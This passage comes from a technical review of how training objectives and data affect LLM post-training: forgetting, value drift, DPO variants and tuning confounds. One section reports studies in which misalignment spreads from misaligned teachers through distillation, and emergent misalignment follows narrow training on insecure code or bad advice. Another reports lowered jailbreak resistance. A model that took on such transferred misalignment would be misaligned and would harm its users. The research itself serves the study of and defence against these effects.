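*Retaining by Doing* reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model trained on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The table shows, in percentage points, the gain on the trained task followed by the average drop on the other tasks, which included mathematics and two safety tests. A negative drop is an improvement.

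| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 25.2, 27.8 | 11.1, 38.5 | 25.5, 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8, 7.7 | 8.6, −0.1 | 7.5, −0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4, 3.4 | 14.6, −0.2 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 24.2, 5.6 | 9.4, 14.6 | 10.4, 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7, 2.9 | 6.4, −0.6 | 11.9, −0.1 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0, 0.2 | 8.4, 0.2 | 29.2, −0.3 |

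The SFT answers came from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. REINFORCE used rewards of 1 and 0 without subtracting a baseline, so, like SFT, it learned only from successes. It gained less than GRPO in every case, which could partly explain why it caused little forgetting. But on Countdown, Qwen gained slightly more from REINFORCE than from SFT, and it lost nothing elsewhere with REINFORCE but 29.2 points with SFT. GRPO's use of failures seems to have helped the models learn the new task more than it helped them keep their old abilities.

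The damage from SFT extended to ordinary conversation. After SFT on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero, but after reinforcement learning on the same task it was 42.0%.

SFT on answers regenerated at every epoch avoided most of the forgetting and reached about the same target accuracy as ordinary SFT, or higher. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. But when the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on MMLU, SFT on answers sampled once from the initial model led to a drop of 14.0 points, compared with 11.9 for SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.5 for GRPO.

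This is a puzzle for the account in *RL's Razor*. Right answers sampled from the initial model follow exactly the distribution that the theory identifies as closest to that model, so SFT on them should cause very little forgetting. One possible explanation is that the training set had at most five samples per prompt. A model that fits a few samples too closely can end up much further from the initial model than the distribution they came from.

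The distance measure also correlated less strongly with forgetting in this study, at only 0.52. In the MMLU example, the initial model's samples produced a smaller divergence than the larger model's answers (3.0 against 9.2) but more forgetting. On Countdown, the initial model's samples produced a divergence of 896 but a drop of only 19.5 points. Each estimate used 100 examples, so some of this is noise, but a single curve is unlikely to fit both tasks.

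Fresh samples may not prevent forgetting when the new task is very different from anything the model already does. One simulation represented old knowledge and the new task as two separate peaks in a distribution. Reinforcement learning left the old peak almost intact, but the model began to forget when the researchers moved the new peak further away.

### Expressed values

For values, the content of the answers matters as well as their source. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on 11 disputed topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during post-training. They used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or staying neutral.

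The first stage was SFT on either WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. On immigration, training on WildChat raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Both runs used the same loss, so the difference comes from the data.

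Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on a common preference dataset, either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, with PPO, DPO or SimPO, and found little further change in the models' values. The two answers in a pair usually took nearly the same stance and differed in style, length or tone.

A simple model shows why this matters more for a preference loss than for a likelihood loss. Let $f(y)$ measure some feature of an answer, such as whether it supports immigration, and suppose training can only change how strongly the model favours that feature:

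$$\pi_\theta(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\theta f(y)}$$

The gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y)$ is then $f(y) - \mathbb{E}[f]$, where $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is the model's current average. The two losses push $\theta$ in proportion to

$$\text{likelihood: } f(y_w) - \mathbb{E}[f], \qquad \text{preference: } f(y_w) - f(y_l)$$

Likelihood training moves the model's average position towards that of the chosen answers. In preference training, the average cancels, leaving only the difference between the two answers. If both answers support immigration equally, the preference loss does not shift the model's position on immigration, however far it is from theirs.

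### Pairs with a wide gap in values

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues took 9,453 prompts from the two preference datasets and had a larger Qwen model write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. In some runs the supportive answer was the chosen one, and in others they swapped the labels, so both sets of runs used identical answers. The table shows the change in the probability of the chosen stance for the Llama model first trained on WildChat. The last two rows average the paper's results for all 11 topics.

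| Topic | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |
| Average | Support | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
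| Average | Oppose | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |

DPO changed the model's values substantially, whether the preferred answers expressed support or opposition. SimPO moved them moderately towards support and hardly at all towards opposition, and PPO left them almost unchanged. Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO shifts a model only partway when the chosen stance conflicts with the values it learned in SFT, because the gradient is strongest for answers to which the reference model already assigns high probability. But DPO gives every pair the same weight at the first step, whatever the reference model's probabilities, and the average shift towards opposition was slightly larger than the shift towards support.

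The differences between algorithms may not come from their losses. DPO used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, 20 times the rate for SimPO and PPO. PPO also trained on the model's own samples, scored by a separate reward model, while DPO and SimPO trained directly on the preference pairs.

PPO's small effect also depended on the earlier training data. In models first trained on Alpaca, PPO increased opposition by an average of 0.36 when opposition was the chosen stance, compared with 0.27 for DPO. The paper reports identical changes for the Llama and Qwen versions of these models, so at least one set must be wrong, but either way PPO does not always preserve a model's values.

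SimPO is also a partial exception to the finding that standard pairs change values little. On UltraFeedback, it raised support for climate action by 0.27 and for immigration by 0.18, about as much as it did with the wide-gap pairs. The gap in values clearly mattered for DPO, but a small average gap does not guarantee stable values.

Bhatia and colleagues did not train a model by likelihood on the chosen answers from the wide-gap pairs. Their results therefore support an interaction among preference methods but don't show whether a preference loss changes values more than a likelihood loss would on the same answers.

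### Learning from answers no better than the model's own

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, did include this control in experiments on general ability. They removed stronger models' answers from UltraFeedback, leaving pairs in which even the chosen answer came from a model weaker than the ones they planned to train. They then trained two Llama models with either SFT on the chosen answers or DPO on the pairs. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

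| Model | Before | SFT on chosen answers | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT made both models worse, as one would expect from imitating weaker answers, but DPO with the same chosen answers made both slightly better.

A simpler experiment isolates one feature, the number of bold headings in an answer. Before this training, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model used 5.9 headings on average. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word in bold. DPO with the labels reversed lowered it from 5.9 to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with three headings in both answers barely changed it, to 6.1.

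The simple model above predicts the direction of each change. The likelihood push is $3 - 5.9 = -2.9$, and the preference push is $3 - 2 = +1$. It also predicts where the direction should change on the path between the losses. With a weight $\alpha$ on the rejected answer, as in REDI, and answers of equal length, the push is

$$(3 - 5.9) - \alpha\,(2 - 5.9) = -2.9 + 3.9\alpha$$

This is negative below $\alpha \approx 0.74$ and positive above it, so the number of headings could fall at low $\alpha$ and rise at high $\alpha$ even though the data is the same. Nobody seems to have tested this by sweeping $\alpha$ on this dataset.

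### Strong gains from weak pairs

In the main experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The chosen answer always came from a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and the rejected one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, so nobody judged the pairs. The table shows the average over 11 benchmarks.

| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, source of the rejected answers | 45.8 |
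| Qwen 3B, source of the chosen answers | 57.5 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, before preference training | 57.2 |
| After SimPO on the weak pairs | 62.4 |
| After DPO on the weak pairs | 63.4 |
| After DPO on the original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

The trained model scored well above both models that wrote its data. It also matched the model trained on the original Tülu 3 pairs, for which much larger models wrote the answers and GPT-4o judged them. The effect does not depend on DPO's reference model, because SimPO, which doesn't use one, gained 5.2 points. The one-point difference between DPO and SimPO means little, since the DPO figure is the best of five random seeds.

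Geng and colleagues compared DPO with likelihood training (SFT) using chosen answers from Qwen models of different sizes, up to 72 billion parameters. SFT helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and its benefit grew with the strength of that model. DPO helped even with chosen answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. It helped more with answers from the 3-billion-parameter model than SFT did with answers from the 72-billion-parameter model.

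This comparison slightly favours DPO, because Geng and colleagues reported the best choice of rejected answers for each source of chosen answers. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had also already been trained on strong answers with SFT, so it may have had less to gain from more SFT on such answers. But neither point explains why SFT on weak answers lowered scores while DPO raised them. The effect of the loss depends on whether the chosen answers are better than the model's own, so the objective and the data interact.

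In 21 combinations of Qwen models, DPO's results improved as the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers grew, until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. The two harmful combinations both paired chosen answers from the 72-billion-parameter model with rejected answers from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter one. These rejected answers were much better than what the 8-billion-parameter model could write, so training may have suppressed good behaviour.

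Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a simple linear classifier, where a student learns to prefer a better teacher's labels to a worse teacher's. The student's own prediction cancels from the gradient, as $\mathbb{E}[f]$ did above. If the better teacher's parameters have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the true ones and the worse teacher's 0.3, the average update has a component of 0.2 in the true direction. This can help a student whose own similarity to the true parameters is already 0.8, whereas training long enough on the better teacher's labels alone would lower that similarity towards 0.5.

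The proof requires the teachers' errors to be mostly unrelated to the student's. Random errors in many dimensions satisfy this, but language models trained on similar text may share mistakes, and preference training could then reinforce those mistakes. With too much training, the student also learns the teachers' errors.

The model that supplies the chosen answers can also be worse on some properties than the model that supplies the rejected ones. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was easier to jailbreak than the smaller Qwen model, and training on their pairs lowered the Tülu model's jailbreak resistance from 90.1% to 74.7%. This difference can't fully explain the drop, because resistance also fell to 82.0% with pairs from two Llama models, where the model that supplied the chosen answers was harder to jailbreak.

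### Whether chosen answers set a ceiling

These gains seem to conflict with the conclusion of Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, that DPO's performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen answers. They consider it unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than its chosen answers. In their experiments, better chosen answers consistently improved the result, while changing the quality of the rejected answers made little difference.

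Their theory, however, does not imply a general ceiling. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected answers, drawn independently, the ideal DPO solution is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Consider a constructed case with three possible answers and $\beta = 1$.

| Distribution | Poor answer | Fair answer | Good answer |
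|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Chosen answers | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Rejected answers | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Ideal DPO solution | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.76 |

DPO raises the probability of the good answer from 0.50 to 0.76, even though the chosen answers are much worse than the reference model's. This happens because good answers are four times as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, and DPO applies that ratio to the reference model.

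A ceiling does appear when the rejected answers come from the reference model. At $\beta = 1$, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ then cancel, and the solution is $\pi_w$. In the example, this would reduce the good answer's probability to 0.20. Pan and colleagues use this case to support their intuition. They also show that DPO essentially becomes SFT on the chosen answers when those answers stay fixed and the rejected ones come from the model being trained.

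Another experiment by Geng and colleagues fits this distinction. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs that each contained one of its own answers and one from the weaker 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The larger model's average score fell from 63.9 to 63.2 when the weaker model's answers were the preferred ones, and rose to 64.3 when its own were. The source of the rejected answers therefore determines whether DPO trains a model to imitate the chosen answers or to go beyond them.

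The findings on rejected answers are also compatible if the gap was already past the point where Geng and colleagues' results levelled off. The findings on chosen answers still conflict somewhat. Pan and colleagues found that better ones helped even with the gap held constant, while Geng and colleagues saw little further benefit once the chosen answers were as good as the model's own. Both could be right if the models Pan and colleagues trained had more to learn from the better answers.

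Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO can't raise the probability of a good answer that is missing from the data, but this holds only if each answer's probability can change independently. In the headings experiment, DPO produced answers with more than 80 headings although no training answer had more than three, so real models can generalise far beyond the data.

### Splitting the budget and mixing the sources

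Experimenters can also vary the data gradually. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) divided a fixed data budget between demonstrations for SFT and pairs for later preference training. With fewer than about 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With larger budgets, a combination worked better, often with a growing share of pairs. Skipping SFT worked poorly on mathematics, and allocating less than 10% of the budget to it improved results on tests such as GSM8K by 15 to 20%.

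This resembles a sweep over $\tau$, but the amount of each kind of data changes along with how much each loss is used. Knowing the best split helps with planning a budget, but it doesn't show whether a model benefited from the likelihood loss or from the demonstrations.

*SimpleMix* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) tests the effect of data more cleanly by keeping DPO fixed and varying the source of the pairs. On-policy pairs worked better for mathematics and coding, while off-policy pairs worked better for open-ended requests such as creative writing. Mixing the two improved AlpacaEval 2 results by about 6% on average over either source alone. So although on-policy data did better in the forgetting experiments, it is not better on every measure of quality.

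### Separating the data from the teacher

On-policy data also don't protect a model from a bad teacher. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) studies subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. In an earlier example, a teacher that liked owls generated number sequences, and a student trained on them came to prefer owls too.

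Askin and colleagues made teachers misaligned by training them on harmful answers of one narrow kind, such as medical advice or summaries of financial texts. A student that started from the same aligned model then learned from the teacher on harmless prompts, in one of three ways:

- With SFT, the student trained on text written by the teacher.
- With off-policy distillation, it used the same kind of text but learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.
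- With on-policy distillation, it wrote its own text, and the teacher supplied only the probabilities of the tokens the student had chosen.

Misalignment spread in all three cases, about equally under the two forms of distillation and less under SFT. Comparing SFT with off-policy distillation is the better test of the objective, because both used the teacher's answers. Matching the teacher's full probabilities passed on more of its misalignment than imitating its text did.

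In ordinary SFT on a teacher's answers, the teacher supplies both the data and the supervision. Distillation lets an experimenter vary them separately. Askin and colleagues kept the teacher fixed and changed the data, for example by using maths problems as prompts or by using another model's answers. The data affected how much misalignment the student inherited, but the teacher determined where it appeared most strongly. The misalignment was stronger on prompts that shared the teacher's harmful task, such as giving advice, than on prompts that shared only its subject, such as medicine.

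None of these methods uses a preference loss, so the study provides no direct evidence about the path from likelihood to preference. It does show that "the data" can mean either the text or the judgement of that text. In preference training, the labels supply the judgement. When Bhatia and colleagues swapped the labels but kept the answers the same, the values changed in the opposite direction.

The table lists what accounted for the difference in each property, with the main reservation.

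| Property | What accounted for the difference | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Data: fresh samples from the model in training | The test of negative examples was weak |
| Values after SFT | Data: the stances in the training answers | Only one loss |
| Values after preference training | Interaction: the algorithms differed most when the two answers disagreed | Learning rates differed by a factor of 20 |
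| Number of headings | Interaction: likelihood followed the chosen level, DPO the difference | One model and a simple feature |
| Ability after training on weak answers | Interaction: SFT lowered scores, DPO raised them | Mostly DPO, on models of up to 8 billion parameters |
| Quality with on- or off-policy pairs | Data, with the better source depending on the task | Only DPO |
| Best split between demonstrations and pairs | Not separable | Loss and data changed together |
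| Amount of inherited misalignment | Both the data and the training method | No preference loss |
| Where inherited misalignment appears | The teacher | No preference loss |

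## Whether the differences survive equal tuning

Changing the loss also changes how far each update moves the model, which learning rate works best and how long training stays useful. An apparent effect of the objective may therefore be an effect of step size. This problem is common, and Bhatia and colleagues' experiment on values is an extreme case because its learning rates differed 20-fold. Some studies have tuned each loss separately to see which differences remain.

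### How the loss changes the best settings

The highest usable learning rate can differ between two losses even with an optimiser such as Adam, which cancels much of the difference in their gradient sizes. A preference loss also lowers the probability of rejected answers, and because a log-probability can fall without limit, large steps can do more damage. In the REDI runs, full weight on the wrong solutions was usable only at low learning rates.

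In DPO, $\beta$ determines how long a pair keeps contributing to training. A pair has lost 90% of its initial weight once the chosen answer's lead, relative to the reference model, reaches $2.94/\beta$ in total log-probability. This lead is 29 at $\beta = 0.1$ but about 980 at $\beta = 0.003$, where most pairs would keep contributing until training ends. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, found that DPO did best at 0.003 on chat data with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and at 0.1 on mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

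Validation loss is a poor guide to choosing DPO settings. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained models of several sizes on a dense grid of settings and found that those with the lowest validation loss were only weakly related to those with the best benchmark scores. Mahadik concludes that DPO needs separate tuning for each model, dataset and evaluation.

### Eight preference losses in one setup

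Gorbatovski and colleagues tested eight losses using the same two stages, SFT followed by preference training, and tuned the learning rate and $\beta$ in the second stage. Two of the eight, ORPO and ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning), normally combine a likelihood term with a preference term in a single stage and have no $\beta$. For these two, the researchers moved the likelihood term into the first stage and added a $\beta$ to the preference term.

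Before adding $\beta$, they tested the first change on the Llama 8B model, using UltraFeedback for both stages. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Likelihood term in the loss | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Yes | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| SFT model | Yes | 13.4% | 11.4% |
| SFT model | No | 24.1% | 16.4% |

The last two rows use the same starting model and the same pairs, so they suggest that the likelihood term lowered ORPO's score by almost 11 points. But the best learning rate for ORPO with the term was $10^{-6}$, the highest that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried from the SFT model. The SFT stage used a rate six times as high, so the gap may instead be due to a learning rate that was too low for ORPO with the term.

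Tuning $\beta$ then added 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. On a simpler task, summarising Reddit posts with a 3-billion-parameter model, tuning $\beta$ added 43.4 points for ASFT, more than the 5.4 points that separated the best and worst of the eight losses after tuning. Without that tuning, ASFT would have looked like a bad loss for summarisation.

The next table gives the tuned results. The Llama columns show length-corrected win rates after SFT on UltraChat and preference training on UltraFeedback, and the Qwen column shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

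| Loss | Type | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | 5.0 | 10.3 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 31.0 |
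| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 30.8 |

Most of the differences between named methods disappeared. Losses that score answers by their odds, as ORPO does, did not perform consistently better or worse than losses that score them relative to a reference model, as DPO does. On the 3-billion-parameter model, all eight losses were within about a point of each other on this measure, although the pairwise losses had a small lead on two other measures.

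The difference that remained on the larger models was between pairwise and pointwise losses. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. A pointwise loss has a separate term for each answer, which pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down regardless of the gap. Suppose the chosen answer scores 3 and the rejected one 1, with $\beta = 1$. The pairwise logistic loss pushes each score by 0.12, in opposite directions. ASFT pushes the chosen score up by 0.05 and the rejected score down by 0.73, although the pair is already in the right order.

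Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that pointwise losses use some of the model's capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt up or down, which doesn't change the ranking. In a toy experiment with tiny networks, pairwise losses did better at three hidden units, and the gap closed above four, when the networks had enough capacity for both shifting and ranking. A likelihood term also raises the chosen answer's score regardless of the rejected answer's, so by the same reasoning it should also leave less capacity for ranking. The results with and without that term fit this prediction, though the doubt about learning rates still applies.

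The best support for the pairwise advantage comes from comparing pairwise and pointwise versions that use the same score. With AlphaPO's score, the pairwise version reached 31.6% on the Qwen 14B benchmarks, compared with 29.2% for the pointwise version.

The tuning was still not quite equal. On Llama 8B, three of the four pointwise losses did best at the lowest learning rate tested, so an even lower one might have narrowed the gap. SimPO was tested at only one learning rate on that model. The researchers also chose settings by benchmark score, which favours lucky runs, but the two groups still didn't overlap when each loss's three best settings were averaged. The pairwise averages were all at least 25.7%, compared with at most 22.8% for the pointwise losses.

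The likelihood stage needed only 5 to 10% of UltraChat, or roughly 10,000 to 21,000 conversations, for the later preference stage to reach at least 95% of the score it reached after SFT on the full dataset. When SFT used less than 5%, DPO and IPO, which both use a reference model, generally lost the least performance.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about DPO's variants. It compares 20 of them, each trained on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with five seeds, and none significantly beat plain DPO, which averaged 49.8%. The paper puts the effect of the loss at about one point, compared with ten for the training paradigm and 50 for model size. However, the test could only have detected large differences. If the reported spread of 2.27 points is the standard deviation across seeds, a variant would have needed a lead of about six points to pass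 the corrected significance threshold.

### Longer training and the lead of SimPO

*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO variants on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Llama wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model chose the best and worst to form a training pair. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

| Method | One epoch, corrected for length | Three epochs, corrected | One epoch, raw | Three epochs, raw |
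|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 38.0% | 43.7% | 37.4% | 43.9% |
| SimPO | 48.0% | 48.4% | 41.2% | 44.6% |

After one epoch, SimPO led DPO by ten points on the corrected measure. After three epochs and some further tuning, its lead was less than five points on the corrected measure and less than one on the raw measure. SimPO improved little after the first epoch, while DPO kept improving. Stopping both methods after one epoch gives them equal training but doesn't show which is better when each has enough.

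Zhao and colleagues also added components to DPO one at a time. Length normalisation raised the corrected win rate from 41.9% to 44.3%, but that run also used a learning rate about three times as high, so the gain cannot be attributed to length normalisation alone.

Adding a likelihood term with $\lambda = 0.1$ to the length-normalised version gives a cleaner comparison, because the other settings stayed the same. It lowered the corrected win rate from 44.3% to 39.9%. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the drop was only one point, and the raw win rate did not change.

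The weight of 0.1 may also be larger than it looks. The paper's formula sums the likelihood term over tokens but divides the preference term by length. For a 200-token answer at the first step, the preference term would push the chosen answer up by 0.025 and the likelihood term by 0.1, four times as much. A smaller weight might have done less harm. AlpacaEval 2 was the only benchmark, so these results don't conflict with the evidence from the SimPO experiments that a likelihood term can protect mathematical ability.

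### Exchanging the parts of two losses

Tuning each loss separately shows whether a gap between two losses survives, but not which part of the loss causes it. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning or Contrastive Learning?*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split two losses into components and swapped them. Their models were rerankers, which score each document's relevance to a search query and sort the documents by score.

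In the SFT version, the model sees one document at a time and learns to answer "yes" if it is relevant and "no" if it isn't. The contrastive version compares the "yes" score of the relevant document with those of several irrelevant documents for the same query. The gradient for each document is a product of two parts:

- The weight is a number that sets how strongly the document affects the update.
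- The direction is a vector that sets which way the model's internal representation moves. For SFT it is the vector for "yes" minus the vector for "no", and for the contrastive loss it is the vector for "yes" alone.

Dai and colleagues trained a model with each combination. The table shows average scores over 40 retrieval datasets.

| | SFT direction | Contrastive direction |
|---|---|---|
| SFT weight | 58.09 | 57.88 |
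| Contrastive weight | 56.99 | 56.40 |

SFT beat the contrastive loss by 1.69 points. Swapping the weight accounts for 1.10 to 1.48 of those points, depending on the direction used, and swapping the direction accounts for 0.21 to 0.59.

During training, the SFT weights were larger. For example, if the relevant document has a "yes" score of 2, four irrelevant ones have −2, and every "no" score is 0, SFT gives each document a weight of 0.12. The contrastive loss gives the relevant document 0.07 and each irrelevant one 0.02, because the model already ranks them correctly. The contrastive weight can also be the larger one. When all the scores are equal, it is 0.8 on the relevant document, while the SFT weight is 0.5.

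Larger weights mean larger gradients, and Dai and colleagues report only one learning rate, $10^{-4}$, so some of the advantage of the SFT weights could come from larger steps. A contrastive run with a higher learning rate would test this. But weight size can't explain all of the advantage. Fixing the weight on relevant documents at 1, higher than either loss normally gives, lowered the score to 49.5. Setting the weight to zero once the model had learned a document raised the score again, to 56.6. Much of the benefit of a good weight comes from shifting training away from examples the model already handles.

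Results from a reranker apply only partly to chat models. Both of the reranker's losses use the relevant and the irrelevant documents, so the experiment avoids the usual problem that likelihood training leaves out the rejected answers. But this also makes its SFT loss different from the likelihood loss used in chat training. The reranker outputs one of two tokens, so effects that depend on long answers, such as length bias or shared openings, cannot occur.

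The ranking of the losses doesn't carry over to chat either. In the reranker, SFT is a pointwise loss, and it beat the loss that compares documents, but pairwise losses did better in Gorbatovski and colleagues' chat experiments. The more useful lesson for chat models is that two losses can differ mainly in how much weight they give each example.

### How closely the model fits harmful data

Step size and training length also affect safety. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and the smaller Phi-4 by likelihood on narrow datasets, such as insecure code and risky financial advice. In most cases, broad misalignment grew as the training loss fell.

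They then tried to break this link by changing the learning-rate schedule. They trained one Qwen model on the financial data with several schedules, some with a single smooth decay and others with repeated rises and falls, and looked for any run with both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than another run. On 24 questions about harmful topics, the largest such advantage in alignment was 14.4 points out of 100. On the full set of 320 questions it was only 1.5 points, so the apparent benefit of some schedules was mostly noise from the small test. The correlation between training loss and alignment on the full set was 0.84.

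Models trained with two different objectives would therefore probably differ in misalignment if they fit the harmful data to different degrees, even if the loss had no effect of its own. In Kolář's experiment, both versions learned the coding task about equally well, so a difference in fit is a less likely explanation there.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that stopping early avoided emergent misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of the task performance. This worked for code, where the model learned the task before the misalignment spread. With bad medical advice, misalignment appeared early, while the model was still learning the task. The paper suggests a lower learning rate for such cases, so the right correction for over-training depends on the data.

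A method can also look effective only because training was short. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) restricts changes to selected internal features to prevent misalignment. This works well for one epoch, but misalignment returns with further training. For the longer runs, the researchers replaced a learning rate that fell linearly from $7.5 \times 10^{-5}$ to zero with a constant $3.75 \times 10^{-5}$. This keeps the average rate over the first epoch the same, a simple way to match update size.

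### A design with 90 runs

None of these studies varies the objective all the way from likelihood to preference on two datasets with separate tuning. Doing so with 5 mixing weights, 2 datasets, 3 learning rates and 3 random seeds would take $5 \times 2 \times 3 \times 3 = 90$ runs. Gorbatovski and colleagues needed three to six hours on eight GPUs for each run. At that rate, the 90 runs would take 90 to 180 GPU-days, fewer than the 651 their own comparison took.

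The REDI loss suits this purpose because its rejected-answer weight $\alpha$ equals the mixing weight $\tau$. The five values could be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Both datasets would use the same prompts. In one, the chosen answers would come from a model stronger than the one being trained, and in the other from a weaker one. The rejected answers would be worse than the chosen ones by a similar amount in both. Geng and colleagues' results suggest that likelihood training should help on the first dataset and hurt on the second, so the experiment can first be checked against a known result.

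The three learning rates should cover a wide range, such as $3 \times 10^{-7}$, $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ and $6 \times 10^{-6}$, which runs from the lowest rate that Gorbatovski and colleagues used for preference training to their rate for SFT. If a mixing weight does best at the lowest or highest rate, the range is too narrow for that weight. The experimenter should choose the best rate on one set of questions and report results on another, with several hundred questions in each.

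Even with the best learning rates, the runs will end at different distances from the starting model. Saving about ten checkpoints per run lets the experimenter compare models that match in some other respect without more training, although each choice of what to match hides some difference between the runs.

| Matched quantity | What the comparison tests | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Update size | Whether equal changes to the weights have different effects | Some changes to the weights affect behaviour much more than others |
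| KL divergence from the start | Whether models that have moved equally far behave differently | Any effect that a loss has because it moves the model further |
| Task accuracy | Which loss has fewer side effects for the same learning | One loss may need much more training, or never reach that accuracy |

When comparing forgetting, matching models on KL divergence could remove most of the effect being studied, since distance from the starting model seems to be a large part of the cause. When comparing safety, it is probably most useful to match models on task accuracy, because this excludes models that stayed safe by learning little. A result that holds under all three kinds of matching is much stronger than one that depends on which kind is used.

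A control with uninformative rejected answers would show whether the comparison itself matters. The experimenter replaces each rejected answer with a second answer from the model that wrote the chosen one, without judging which is better. If $z$ is the log-probability of an answer $y$ from that model, the average gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{REDI}}] = -(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\nabla_\theta z}{|y|}\right]$$

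This is the likelihood gradient multiplied by $1-\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.75$, the control is on average likelihood training with a quarter of the gradient and some added noise. Adam would scale up both the small gradient and its noise, so here too the experimenter should compare matched checkpoints. Running the control at this value of $\alpha$ with both datasets, all three learning rates and all three seeds adds 18 runs. If the control gives the same result as the real pairs, the benefit came from weaker or noisier likelihood training, and the content of the rejected answers did not matter.

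The main patterns to look for, after matching, are these:

- An objective effect appears as a similar slope in $\alpha$ on both datasets. It should continue between 0.25 and 1, where every run uses the same answers.
- A data effect appears as two flat curves with a steady gap between them.
- An interaction appears as curves with different slopes. For example, general ability might rise with $\alpha$ on the weak answers and hardly change on the strong ones.
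- If there is a slope before matching but none after it, $\alpha$ mattered only because it changed how far the model moved or how much it learned.
- If the whole change happens between 0 and 0.25, and the control doesn't reproduce it, the likely cause is the information in the rejected answers.

Three seeds are only enough to detect large effects. Suppose the standard deviation of scores between seeds is two points. At one learning rate, the difference between $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, averaged over both datasets, has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The interaction, which is how much that difference changes from one dataset to the other, has a standard error of 2.3 points, so an interaction of three or four points could easily go unnoticed.

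## What released models and their recipes show

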